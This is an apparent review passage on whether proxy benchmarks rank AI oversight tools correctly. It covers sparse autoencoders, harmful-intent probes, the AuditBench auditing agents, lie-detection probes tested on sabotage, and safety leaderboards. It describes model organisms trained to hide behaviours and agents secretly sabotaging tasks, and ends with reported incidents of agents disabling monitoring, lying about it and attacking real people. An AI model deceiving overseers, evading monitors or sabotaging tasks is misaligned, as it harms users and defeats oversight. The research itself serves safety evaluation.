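Researchers can check the outputs of probes and guard models against labels. Interpretability tools describe what happens inside a model, and nobody has a list of correct descriptions to compare theirs with. Researchers therefore rank these tools by indirect scores and hope that the highest-scoring tools will also be best at detecting harmful requests, changing a model's behaviour or uncovering hidden behaviour.

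### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can recognise, such as Italian topics or the phrase "living room". An encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of feature values $h$, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from that list:

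$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds up the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero. $\lambda$ sets the strength of this effect. Newer designs limit the number of active features in other ways. Training needs no labelled examples, so an autoencoder might find a concept that nobody thought to look for.

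Developers mostly compare autoencoders with SAEBench, a collection of tests that includes:

- Sparse probing. A classifier tries to recognise a concept, such as a profession, from only a few features.
- Spurious correlation removal. Researchers train a probe on deliberately biased data, for example with only male doctors. They then switch off the features most associated with the irrelevant concept and measure how much of the bias disappears.
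- Targeted probe perturbation. Researchers train a probe for each of several professions, switch off the features that matter most to one probe, and check that the others still work.
- Automated interpretability. One language model describes a feature from texts that activate it, and a second uses the description to predict which other texts will.

### Checking the scores against known features

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses artificial activations because no one knows the true features of a real language model. Each activation is the sum of a few features, which are directions drawn from a fixed set of 16,384 and given random strengths. Some features occur only when a "parent" feature does, and some are much more common than others. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on this data, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Each autoencoder could represent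 only 4,096 of the features, presumably the most common ones.

To measure true quality, Chanin paired each learned direction with a true one and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs, which is 1 for a perfect match. The table shows the rank correlation (Spearman's rho) between this average and each benchmark score. The columns are for different numbers of features used by the classifier or switched off by the researcher.

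| Score | Fewest features | Middle | Most features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single concepts (1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combined concepts (1, 4, 16) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Spurious correlation removal (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracks true quality fairly well, but the test is too easy. With 16 features, nearly every autoencoder scored above 99% accuracy at detecting single concepts, although true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

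The ranking on spurious correlation removal depends on how many features are switched off, a number that a developer could choose almost arbitrarily. The score favours better autoencoders when 10 features are switched off and worse ones when 500 are. Even at the usual setting of 10, 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders scored higher than a perfect one that Chanin built from the true directions.

Targeted probe perturbation did not correlate with true quality at its usual setting of 10. At every setting, it correlated better when the test used features that the autoencoders had no room to learn, which suggests that it measures something other than true quality.

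The two weaker scores also misbehaved on a real model, Gemma 2 2B. With 500 features switched off, both fell as training went on, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one. They were noisy too. Over five runs on the same autoencoder, targeted probe perturbation with 50 features averaged 0.094, with a standard deviation of 0.021. A developer who scores two autoencoders once each would need a difference of about

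$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times 0.021 \approx 0.08$$

to be confident that it was real, which is almost as large as the average score.

The scores are least helpful for comparing small variations on one design, which is the comparison developers usually make. When Chanin compared very different autoencoders, the rankings from different scores had an average correlation of 0.44, but the average was 0.08 for four variants of the same design. Chanin trained each variant three times, and on several scores, including sparse probing with a single feature, a different variant ranked first each time.

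A score can also rank trained autoencoders sensibly without showing that training achieved much. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in another artificial dataset. According to Chanin's summary of their work, baselines with random features matched trained autoencoders on sparse probing and automated interpretability.

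Agreement between benchmarks also doesn't prove that their scores are valid. *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) introduced a cheaper interpretability score and compared it with SAEBench's. Across 48 autoencoders, the two scores put 77.3% of pairs in the same order, with a rho of 0.71. However, the researchers had tuned their formula to maximise this agreement, and a simpler version reached 0.55. Chanin also couldn't check SAEBench's interpretability score against known features, because artificial activations come with no text to describe.

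### Readable features and useful ones

Features that people can easily describe might also be good handles for controlling a model. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this by comparing automated interpretability with steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a feature's direction to its activations:

$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + \alpha\, m_f\, v_f$$

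Here $v_f$ is the feature's direction, $m_f$ is its typical scale, such as its highest value, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the feature represents cake, the steered model should mention cake in its answers. A judge rates each answer from 0 to 2 on three criteria: whether the concept appears, whether the answer still follows the user's instruction, and whether it is fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives 0.

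The study covered 90 autoencoders, with five designs at six levels of sparsity on each of three language models. Kendall's tau between the two scores was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the two scores put about 65% of pairs of autoencoders in the same order. Both tests use ordinary concepts, so the study compares two general benchmarks.

The relationship was strongest in the sparsest autoencoders:

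| Active features per token (approximate) | 50 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 520 | 820 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.22 | −0.05 |

Each value is calculated from only 15 autoencoders, and only the first is statistically significant. The interpretability score could give some guidance to a developer who has settled on 50 active features, but there is no sign that it helps with several hundred.

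Wang and colleagues then looked for the features that steer best by amplifying one feature at a time and keeping those that most changed how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were. This raised steering scores by 52.52% on average compared with the best earlier selection method. Among the selected features, the correlation between interpretability and steering vanished or turned negative. However, the paper's method outline describes this correlation as using each autoencoder's gain from selection rather than its final steering score. An autoencoder that already steered well had less room to gain, which could by itself weaken the correlation.

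### Autoencoder probes on ordinary tasks and harmful requests

Two related projects from 2025 let us compare a general benchmark with a safety-relevant test. Both tested whether a probe works better when it uses an autoencoder's features instead of the model's raw activations. The hope was that a probe limited to a few meaningful features would be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoder probes with standard methods on 113 ordinary classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. The autoencoder probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard methods, including logistic regression, applied to the raw activations.

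To imitate a real choice of method, the researchers picked the one with the best validation score for each task, first from the standard methods alone and then with autoencoder probes added. The autoencoder probes had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them also didn't improve the average score when training examples were scarce or the classes were unbalanced, and they did no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong.

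On eight tasks with shifted test data, logistic regression on raw activations generally performed better. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a single autoencoder feature had an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the prompts into French, because the feature wasn't active on the French phrase.

For the safety-relevant test, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. The training data included several jailbreaks, as well as harmless prompts containing harmful text, such as a request to count its words. The out-of-distribution test used prompts from other datasets, new jailbreaks and new harmless framings.

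An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on both familiar and shifted data. A probe using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, the autoencoder probe did well on familiar data but clearly worse on shifted data. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder discards information about harmful intent.

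The ranking therefore matched on the ordinary tasks and the safety task, with raw activations ahead on both. A team that relied on the 113 ordinary tasks would have chosen the right method. It might have learned less from an easy safety test, since the 20-feature probe also did well on familiar harmful requests.

This is a modest success for general benchmarks. It covers only two kinds of probe, and the projects shared two researchers and used autoencoders from the same Google collection. The linear probe's near-perfect result also depends on its data. The DeepMind training set included jailbreaks and harmless framings, which may have helped the probe handle unfamiliar requests. The probes in *False Sense of Security* failed on such requests.

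However, Gallifant and colleagues (2025) found that autoencoder probes beat the baselines on safety-relevant datasets, according to Kantamneni and colleagues. If that holds, the ranking on ordinary tasks would be the wrong guide to safety tasks. But the autoencoder probes in that study read many tokens, while the baselines read only one. Kantamneni and colleagues tested the effect of this difference. Their autoencoder probes won on 2.2% of datasets when both sides read only the last token, 19.6% when only the autoencoder probes could use the whole text, and 8.7% when the baselines could too.

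The same project compared eight autoencoder designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs were slightly better for probing, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by members of the same team, notes that newer designs had improved on reconstruction and concludes that reconstruction error may be a poor proxy for performance on practical tasks.

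Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders, citing their own results and similar ones elsewhere. They still found autoencoders useful for exploring data, using the features to discover, for example, that harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before comparing the probes, which may have helped the linear probe as well.

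### Auditing tools in the hands of an agent

A probe for harmful intent is built to detect a known problem, whereas an investigator in an alignment audit has to form a hypothesis about what the problem is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested how much various tools help with this.

Researchers built 56 model organisms from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method only showed the model good evasive answers, while the stricter one also penalised confessions.

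The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It audited every suspect model 16 times in each of 13 set-ups. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The table shows some of the success rates.

| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate (%) |
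|---|---|---|
| Text completion, automated | A helper model writes many openings for the suspect to continue as plain text | 58.0 |
| User sampling, automated | The suspect writes the user's messages in many invented settings | 53.2 |
| Prefilling, automated | A helper model writes the first words of many of the suspect's answers | 51.6 |
| None | Chat only | 35.5 |
| The same three tools, operated by the agent | | 34.5 to 35.0 |
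| Petri | Provides records of 50 conversations from an earlier automated audit | 30.9 |
| Honesty steering | Pushes the suspect's activations towards honesty | 22.3 |

The researchers also scored each tool alone, because full audits were too expensive to repeat for every design decision. They ran each tool on fixed inputs and scored its output in two ways. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 read all the output at once and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. In the other, a judge that already knew the hidden behaviour decided whether each piece of output was strong evidence of it. Both measures and the full audits use the same kind of model organism, so comparing the measures with the audits is a comparison between safety-relevant tests.

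Tools that did well alone often failed to help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it. They document the gap with examples rather than a rank correlation between the tools' scores alone and their scores when the agent uses them.

The first problem is that agents don't use good tools enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. In models trained on documents, the automated version of the tool reliably exposed certain behaviours, but agents operating the tool themselves found them in only about 15% of runs. A test on fixed inputs can't detect this problem, because the researchers have already decided when to use the tool and what input to give it.

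The second explanation is that some tools produce misleading output. Under honesty steering, models often produced confessions to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort investigating them. The researchers had chosen the steering strength partly by how often the output contained strong evidence, yet the agent did 13 points worse with the finished tool than with chat alone. Agents that read Petri's records questioned the model being audited about a third as often as agents without them. They found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone, but found concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60 with chat alone.

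Finally, the strong-evidence measure overstates how useful evidence is to an investigator, because the judge already knows the answer. For example, one model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming. A judge that knows about the cheating can see that these features are relevant, but the agents went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code.

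The autoencoder did help in some audits. Agents discovered one document-trained model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs using only chat and in 8 with autoencoder features, but in 15 with automated text completion. In a blog post about the project, Sheshadri and colleagues warn that evaluating auditing tools in isolation may give a misleading picture of their practical value.

The ranking in full audits also depends on how the suspect models were trained. Automated text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits of the two groups trained on documents. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on models trained on conversations. On the hardest group, which was trained on conversations with the stricter method of preventing confessions, nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

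Tools that read or change activations, including the autoencoder, raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the milder method, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on models with the stricter one. The researchers had tuned their tools only on models with the milder method, which may partly explain the difference.

The test models can have unintended faults too. In an early version, many of the strictly trained models learned to add made-up user messages to the end of their answers because of a data error. The researchers retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The figures above come from the corrected version, but they are still based on only one base model and one fairly weak investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that how a tool is packaged may matter less as agents become more capable, which would narrow the gap between the automated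 tools and those agents operate themselves.

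## Where the order held and where it changed

Most of the cases so far involve some reordering. That may partly reflect selection, because researchers have more reason to publish a ranking that changed than one that held. Three further studies from 2026 help give a more balanced view, although one ranks models rather than tools.

### Probes trained on falsehoods and tested on sabotage

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, half of which end in a false statement. In most of that half, the text itself reveals the falsehood. For example, an assistant gives a deceptive answer and then replies "Yes" when the user asks whether the answer was accurate.

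The researchers then tested the probes on AI agents that carried out a user's task while secretly pursuing another, such as sending $5,000 to a stranger's account. The agents worked in two benchmarks, SHADE-Arena (payments, email and similar tasks) and BashArena (system administration). A probe for false statements can't recognise a bank transfer as sabotage, so after each step the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They compared the probe's scores $f$ for two scripted answers:

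$$s = f(\text{"No"}) - f(\text{"Yes"})$$

For an agent that has started on its hidden task, "No" is a lie.

More training data raised the AUROC on SHADE-Arena for all four kinds of probe on each of the three largest agents, with no clear sign of levelling off at 153,000 examples. Between 39,000 and 153,000 examples, though, ten of the twelve gains were only 0.01 or less. With the number of examples fixed, adding more kinds of falsehood helped little, much as Hopkins and colleagues found for fine-tuned detectors. These results show that probes can score high on an unfamiliar task, but they don't show which probe to pick.

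Comparing the probes' AUROCs on held-out falsehoods with the share of sabotage steps they caught at a 1% false positive rate in SHADE-Arena shows whether their order held. The linear and small-network probes read one token, while the covariance and axial probes read the whole final exchange across several layers.

| Probe | Nemotron-3 Ultra: falsehoods | Nemotron-3 Ultra: sabotage caught (%) | Kimi K3: falsehoods | Kimi K3: sabotage caught (%) |
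|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axial | 0.9985 | 29.9 | 0.9988 | 61.2 |
| Covariance | 0.9978 | 29.1 | 0.9985 | 64.5 |
| Small network | 0.9823 | 39.2 | 0.9173 | 30.5 |
| Linear | 0.9688 | 45.6 | 0.9230 | 16.4 |

On Kimi K3, the falsehood test correctly separates the two probes that are better at catching sabotage from the two that are worse, and the rank correlation between the two tests (rho) is 0.6. On Nemotron, rho is −0.8, and the simplest probe catches the most sabotage despite scoring lowest on falsehoods. Four probes are too few for a precise correlation, and the falsehood scores for the two simpler designs are averages over single layers, whereas the sabotage test combined the layers. Still, a team that chose the axial probe for Nemotron would have caught about a third less sabotage than one that chose the linear probe.

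The ranking of probes against prompted judges is more consistent. In BashArena, the covariance probe beat every prompted judge on all three agents. On Qwen3.5-397B, for example, it caught 73% of sabotage steps, compared with 35% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 42% for the agent monitoring itself. In SHADE-Arena, the best probe led on two of the three agents, but on the third, Kimi K3, GPT-6.1 Sol narrowly beat it, 65.1% to 64.5%.

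Much of the probes' lead over the monitors comes from the strict threshold. On Qwen3.5-397B in BashArena, the probe and Haiku had almost equal AUROCs, at 0.980 and 0.976. The monitors gave whole-number scores up to 100, and a refusal to score a step counted as 100. On 4.6% to 11.9% of harmless BashArena steps, Sol gave a score of 100 or its provider blocked the request, so no threshold could keep its false positive rate to 1%. The probes also had access to more information. The context of the model being probed included the agents' instructions to pursue the hidden task, but the researchers withheld those instructions and the agents' reasoning from the monitors.

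Probes can have a larger advantage when the text contains no evidence of a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight model organisms, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, for particular hidden goals. The axial probe's AUROC was at least 0.90 on five of the eight. But comparing the probabilities the model assigned to admitting and denying a lie did about as well, and both methods had a median AUROC of 0.91. Such direct questions also need to be tested on ordinary models. Llama 3.3 70B, which had no training to sandbag, gave three false positives when Cooney and colleagues asked it 11 questions about sandbagging.

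### Models trained to censor

Models built to lie may differ from models that deceive for other reasons. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) instead used two Chinese Qwen3 models trained to censor political topics. These models often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests but sometimes answer correctly. The table shows how well five methods distinguished false answers from true ones, as balanced accuracy in percent.

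| Method | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 VL 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model judges the answer as if another model wrote it | 86.3 | 83.2 |
| The same, after general honesty training | 79.8 | 85.8 |
| Model is asked about its own last answer | 75.3 | 34.4 |
| The same, after general honesty training | 61.1 | 63.1 |
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 71.3 | 82.7 |

The order is broadly the same as on artificial liars. Prompted judges also came first overall on Liars' Bench and in the tests by Cooney and colleagues. Hopkins and colleagues also found that models did better when asked about an AI in a transcript than when asked about themselves. On the smaller censored model, though, the probe performed about as well as the plain judge and raised far fewer false alarms (3.2% against 29.0%).

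But the judge could check these answers against its own knowledge, as it could in the detection contest, so the agreement may not hold for lies about a hidden goal.

The ranking of one technique for drawing out the truth did change. Having the suspect model write the user's messages had worked well in earlier audits, and an automated version came second in AuditBench. The closest equivalent lowered the average honesty score of the larger censored model from 42.8 to 37.9 and that of the smaller one from 17.2 to 15.5. The techniques and goals weren't identical, but a team relying on the earlier audits would have expected an improvement.

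### Averages that mix different tests

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) ranked language models on newly generated harmful prompts and compared the order with that of a public safety leaderboard. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was −0.016, with a 95% interval from −0.394 to 0.360. The leaderboard averages nine tests, seven of which measure whether models refuse harmful requests and two whether their output contains harmful language. When the leaderboard average included only the refusal tests, tau rose to 0.670, with an interval from 0.478 to 0.841.

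Two of the nine tests can have this effect because differences in an average come mostly from the tests on which scores vary most. The Qwen3.5 models scored about 42% on one of the output tests, which takes 58/9 ≈ 6.4 points off their average on a leaderboard that spans only 14.1 points. Qwen3.5-27B was therefore 21st of 24 on the leaderboard, but third on the new prompts, with 99.1% safe answers. Deniz and colleagues attribute the low output scores to refusals, which give a classifier little text to assess, though it isn't clear why a short refusal should count as harmful.

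The leaderboard's top model can still be a good choice when the correlation is near zero. Claude 3.5 ranked first on the leaderboard and second on the new prompts, 0.1 points behind the winner.

Mixing different kinds of tests into one score doesn't always reduce agreement with the new ranking. On ten models that also appear in HELM Safety, another leaderboard, HELM's overall average agreed with the new ranking slightly better than its refusal tests alone did (0.600 against 0.511). The original mixed score reached 0.467 on the same ten models, which include no Qwen3.5 models. The harm from mixing therefore depends heavily on which models are compared. The study ranks models, but the same arithmetic applies when a team averages a detector's scores over several tests.

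### The cases side by side

The table shows these results next to the earlier cases. When a study has several comparisons, the table includes the one closest to the choice a team would face.

| Study and tools | Two tests | How far apart | Rank agreement | Best stays best? | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agnimo and colleagues: 46 uncertainty estimators | Short questions; faithfulness to a document | General benchmark and safety test | tau near 0 | No | Strong, but three small models |
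| Kantamneni and colleagues, Smith and colleagues: two kinds of probe | Ordinary tasks; harmful intent | General benchmark and safety test | Same order | Yes | Moderate; another study disagrees |
| Kramár and colleagues: 12 probes | Short prompts; long prompts | Same failure, new length | rho 0.56 | Yes | Strong for large gaps only |
| Hopkins and colleagues: fine-tuned and prompted detectors | Familiar lies; new lies | New kinds of lie | Not computed | Often not | Moderate; doubtful labels |
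| Cooney and colleagues: four lie detectors | Prompted lies; trained lies | New kind and origin of lie | Only the judge keeps its place | Yes | Moderate; test favours the judge |
| Al Zami and colleagues: three lie detectors | Liars' Bench; hidden contest sets | New lies and models | Reversed | No | Moderate |
| EleutherAI: six baselines | Iris; Notus | Two sets of unknown lies | rho 0.09 | No, by AUROC | Weak; Notus scores near chance |
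| Hollinsworth and colleagues: four probes | Falsehoods; sabotage | Statements and actions | rho −0.8 and 0.6 | Depends on the model | Weak for order |
| Casademunt and colleagues: five methods | Earlier artificial liars; censored models | New origin of lie | Broadly similar | First or close | Moderate; different tools |
| Young: nine guard models | Public prompts; new prompts | Same failure, new wording | rho 0.10, or about 0.57 for harmful prompts | No | Moderate; 145 new prompts |
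| He and colleagues: seven injection defences | Fixed attacks; adaptive attacks | Attacker responds | rho 0.1 and −0.1 | No | Moderate; 40 cases per model |
| Bayoumi and colleagues: three jailbreak defences | Fixed attacks; adaptive attacks | Attacker responds | Same on one of two models | Yes | Moderate |
| Li and colleagues: five tools | Harmful requests; harmful answers | Different target | rho 0.7 | No, but within noise | Weak |
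| Karne: seven monitors | Blunt requests; indirect ones the model answers | New wording | rho −0.1 | No | Moderate; one model |
| Chanin: 35 autoencoders | Benchmark scores; known features | Score and true quality | rho −0.64 to 0.87 | Not reported | Strong on artificial data |
| Sheshadri and colleagues: auditing tools | Fixed inputs; full audits | Tool alone and in use | Not computed | Often not | Moderate |
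| Deniz and colleagues: language models | Mixed safety score; new prompts | Mixed and single target | tau −0.016, or 0.670 for refusal tests | Nearly | Strong, but not about tools |

Only the top two rows compare a general benchmark with a safety-relevant test. The order of the uncertainty estimators changed between the benchmark and the test, while ordinary probes stayed ahead of autoencoders. One likely reason is that the uncertainty estimators use quite different kinds of evidence, whereas an autoencoder's features come from the same activations that an ordinary probe reads, with some information lost. The ordinary probe's advantage is therefore likely to persist across tasks.

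### What separates the cases

Six factors explain much of the difference between the rows. They often occur together, and few of the experiments change only one.

**Shared or different targets.** Rankings of uncertainty estimators agreed fairly well between short answers and long texts, which both test recall, but not between short answers and faithfulness to a document. Rankings on the refusal tests in SSP-Bench also agreed better when the tests had the same target. The follow-up question in the sabotage study may have helped the probes by turning a harmful action into a false statement, which they had learned to detect. However, the guard models changed order on new harmful prompts even though the target was the same. An order can also hold across different targets, since ordinary probes beat autoencoder probes on both ordinary tasks and harmful requests.

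**A detector can rely on a shortcut that is present in only one test.** *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues) trained detectors on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text. The detectors caught 89% of sandbagging when the test mixed text from different models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive text came from the same model. They had learned to tell the models apart, and could do so even when both were honest.

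An alternative method asks the same question in several ways. *Same Question, Different Lies* sets out the theory that real ignorance produces consistent confusion, while feigned ignorance produces answers that vary. The method caught 67% of feigned ignorance at a 5% false positive rate. If the figures are comparable, the embedding detectors would have ranked higher on the mixed test and the alternative method higher on the controlled test.

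*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) found that a probe meant to detect whether a model was being tested relied on format as a shortcut. The probe misclassified 94.5% of ordinary user requests as tests when they were rewritten in a benchmark's format. Training on data that separated format from purpose cut this to 7.2%.

Shortcuts can also preserve a ranking. Answer length probably preserved the attention score's rank on document faithfulness and refusal. Shortcuts also don't explain every change in ranking, such as the drop of the injection classifier PIGuard under adaptive attack.

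Changing the length or form of the inputs changed some rankings but not others. The plain attention probe for Gemini failed on long prompts, while the rolling-window design stayed near the top. Indirect wording moved gpt-oss-safeguard from last place to first. However, one Gemini probe ranked first on both short and long prompts, and adding long prompts to the training data fixed the attention probe's failure. The sabotage probes also worked on long records, although they were trained mostly on conversations. This may be because they read only the final question and answer.

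When attackers adapted to the defences, the clearest change in order was PIGuard's fall from first place to last. On Qwen, the other injection defences largely kept their order, so adaptation mainly hurt one vulnerable tool. The layered jailbreak defence also stayed first, although its protection fell sharply. There is less evidence on lie detection, because most of the suspect models had no chance to adjust to the detector. One exception is *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), in which one team trained models to underperform and another team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably.

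Mixed scores can conceal failures, most clearly in SSP-Bench. On Liars' Bench, the prompted judge led overall but failed on denied knowledge. The HELM result counts against a general rule, as does the finding that accuracy and completeness labels for long texts ranked uncertainty estimators in nearly the same order.

The rankings of Natarajan and colleagues' deception probes had an average rho of 0.69 between random halves of one dataset. The sample sizes and tools differ, but by that rough standard, the rho of 0.7 for harmful requests and answers doesn't indicate a real change. Noise could also explain most of the reordering on Notus. It can't explain the largest changes, such as semantic density's fall on the document task or the attention probe's failure on long prompts.

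## Choosing oversight tools before the failure can be observed

When a team can't test its tools on the failure it fears, it has to rank them on a proxy, a test that stands in for that failure. A simple model shows how much worse the team's choice of tools is when the proxy is weak.

### The cost of a weak proxy

Give each of $n$ tools a proxy score $X$ and a true quality $Y$, both rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Assume that the tools are independent draws from a joint normal distribution in which $X$ and $Y$ have correlation $r$. Tools with proxy score $x$ then have an average true quality of $rx$. The team picks the tool with the highest proxy score, so

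$$E[Y_{\text{chosen}}] = r\,E[\max(X_1,\dots,X_n)] = r\,m_n$$

where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. A random pick has an expected quality of 0, and a team that could see true quality would get $m_n$. For 46 tools, the number of uncertainty estimators that Agnimo and colleagues ranked, $m_n$ is about 2.2.

Their study reports Kendall's tau, which converts to a correlation under the same assumptions:

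$$r = \sin\left(\frac{\pi\tau}{2}\right)$$

The table uses two values of tau in line with their results, one for a change of task and one for a change of model on short answers or long texts.

| What changes between proxy and target | tau | r | Expected quality of the leader (standard deviations) | Chance that the leader is below average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.4 | About 35% |
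| Model | 0.66 | 0.86 | 1.9 | Under 1% |

Adding candidates hardly helps when the proxy is weak. With 1,000 tools, $m_n$ is only about 3.2, so a correlation of 0.17 gives an expected quality of 0.55. Improving the proxy slightly, to a correlation of 0.27, gives 0.60 with only the original 46 tools.

The formula is too optimistic when the agreement comes mainly from the bottom of the ranking. In the estimator study, the worst methods did badly almost everywhere while the leaders changed, so part of the positive tau reflects agreement about tools that nobody would choose. Many of the 46 estimators are also close variants of one another, which makes $m_n$ smaller than it would be for 46 independent draws. And if several tools score near the maximum on the proxy, the proxy can't separate them, whatever the overall correlation. A more basic problem is that the team needs to know $r$, but it can't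 estimate the correlation between a test and a failure it has no examples of.

### Why the true test may not exist

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue that the field lacks examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, which they need to test a detector for strategic deception. The paper defines strategic deception as systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome.

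One obstacle is telling whether a model misleads people strategically, because of what they will believe, or out of habit, because the behaviour was rewarded in the past. Researchers can vary the model's situation to test this. If the behaviour continues when it is clearly not fooling anyone, that suggests a habit, but the results may be hard to interpret. One model learned to summarise loan applications under a reward that favoured certain nationalities and a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. It began describing applicants of disfavoured nationalities more critically, which got past the monitor. The model may have planned this or only picked up a way of writing, and in the second case a detector that recognises plans might find nothing.

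Role-play is another problem, because a model that treats a prompt as fiction may say false things without meaning to mislead anyone. Smith and colleagues showed several Google models the prompts from MASK, the honesty benchmark, and asked whether they would expect such prompts in real use. The larger and newer models mostly said the prompts were implausible. When asked who would write them, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher.

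A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Gemini was told that it was the rival model Qwen, it was very hard to persuade otherwise, though it readily dropped its role after a MASK prompt. Its claim to be Qwen may therefore be a sincere mistake, even though the same model gives a different answer in another conversation.

Some researchers who build lie detectors are more hopeful. They propose detecting statements the model believes are false, without judging its intentions, because they can measure what a model believes about many factual claims. Smith and colleagues agree that asking a question in several wordings is often a good way to measure this, but it is least reliable when a model is keeping up a lie, which is the case that matters. Another reply is that deceiving and playing a deceiver may not be distinct, since a language model may have no settled character underneath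 its roles. On this view, what matters is whether the model would drop the role once real harm was at stake, which is hard to test without creating real stakes.

Labels taken from a model's written reasoning avoid some of these problems. If the model writes that it intends to deceive, there is little doubt about the label. But a model that deceives without writing down its intention is labelled honest. Such labels also favour tools that read the reasoning, so the method of labelling affects the ranking. Smith and colleagues accept the approach for current models but doubt that it will last. Evidence from OpenAI supports that doubt. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they write. They expect models to become harder to monitor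 through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

Researchers who use model organisms still need to show that the model holds the belief it is supposed to be denying. Cooney and colleagues looked at seven families of openly available model organisms and found that most came with only limited evidence of this. They tested their own models indirectly. In the models that denied knowing the user's gender, gender still affected 60% to 78% of answers to other questions where it was relevant.

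This leads to a circularity, which Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. To prove that a test case is a lie, its builder has to show that the model believes the opposite, which is already a form of lie detection. The test set therefore contains only lies that somebody could detect by some means. The builder can partly avoid the circularity by using evidence that the tools under test don't receive, such as behaviour in a separate conversation. But lies that leave no such evidence never enter the test, and a tool's rank on the others may be a poor guide to how well it detects these.

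Even after a real incident, it can be hard to tell what kind of failure occurred. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, reports that OpenAI agents disabled safety monitoring during routine coding and that one denied having done so, for reasons still unknown. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test through their software supply chain. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A researcher could easily label the attack as harmful but would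 struggle to say whether the model's justification was a lie, an error or a habit of writing.

### Models that suspect a test

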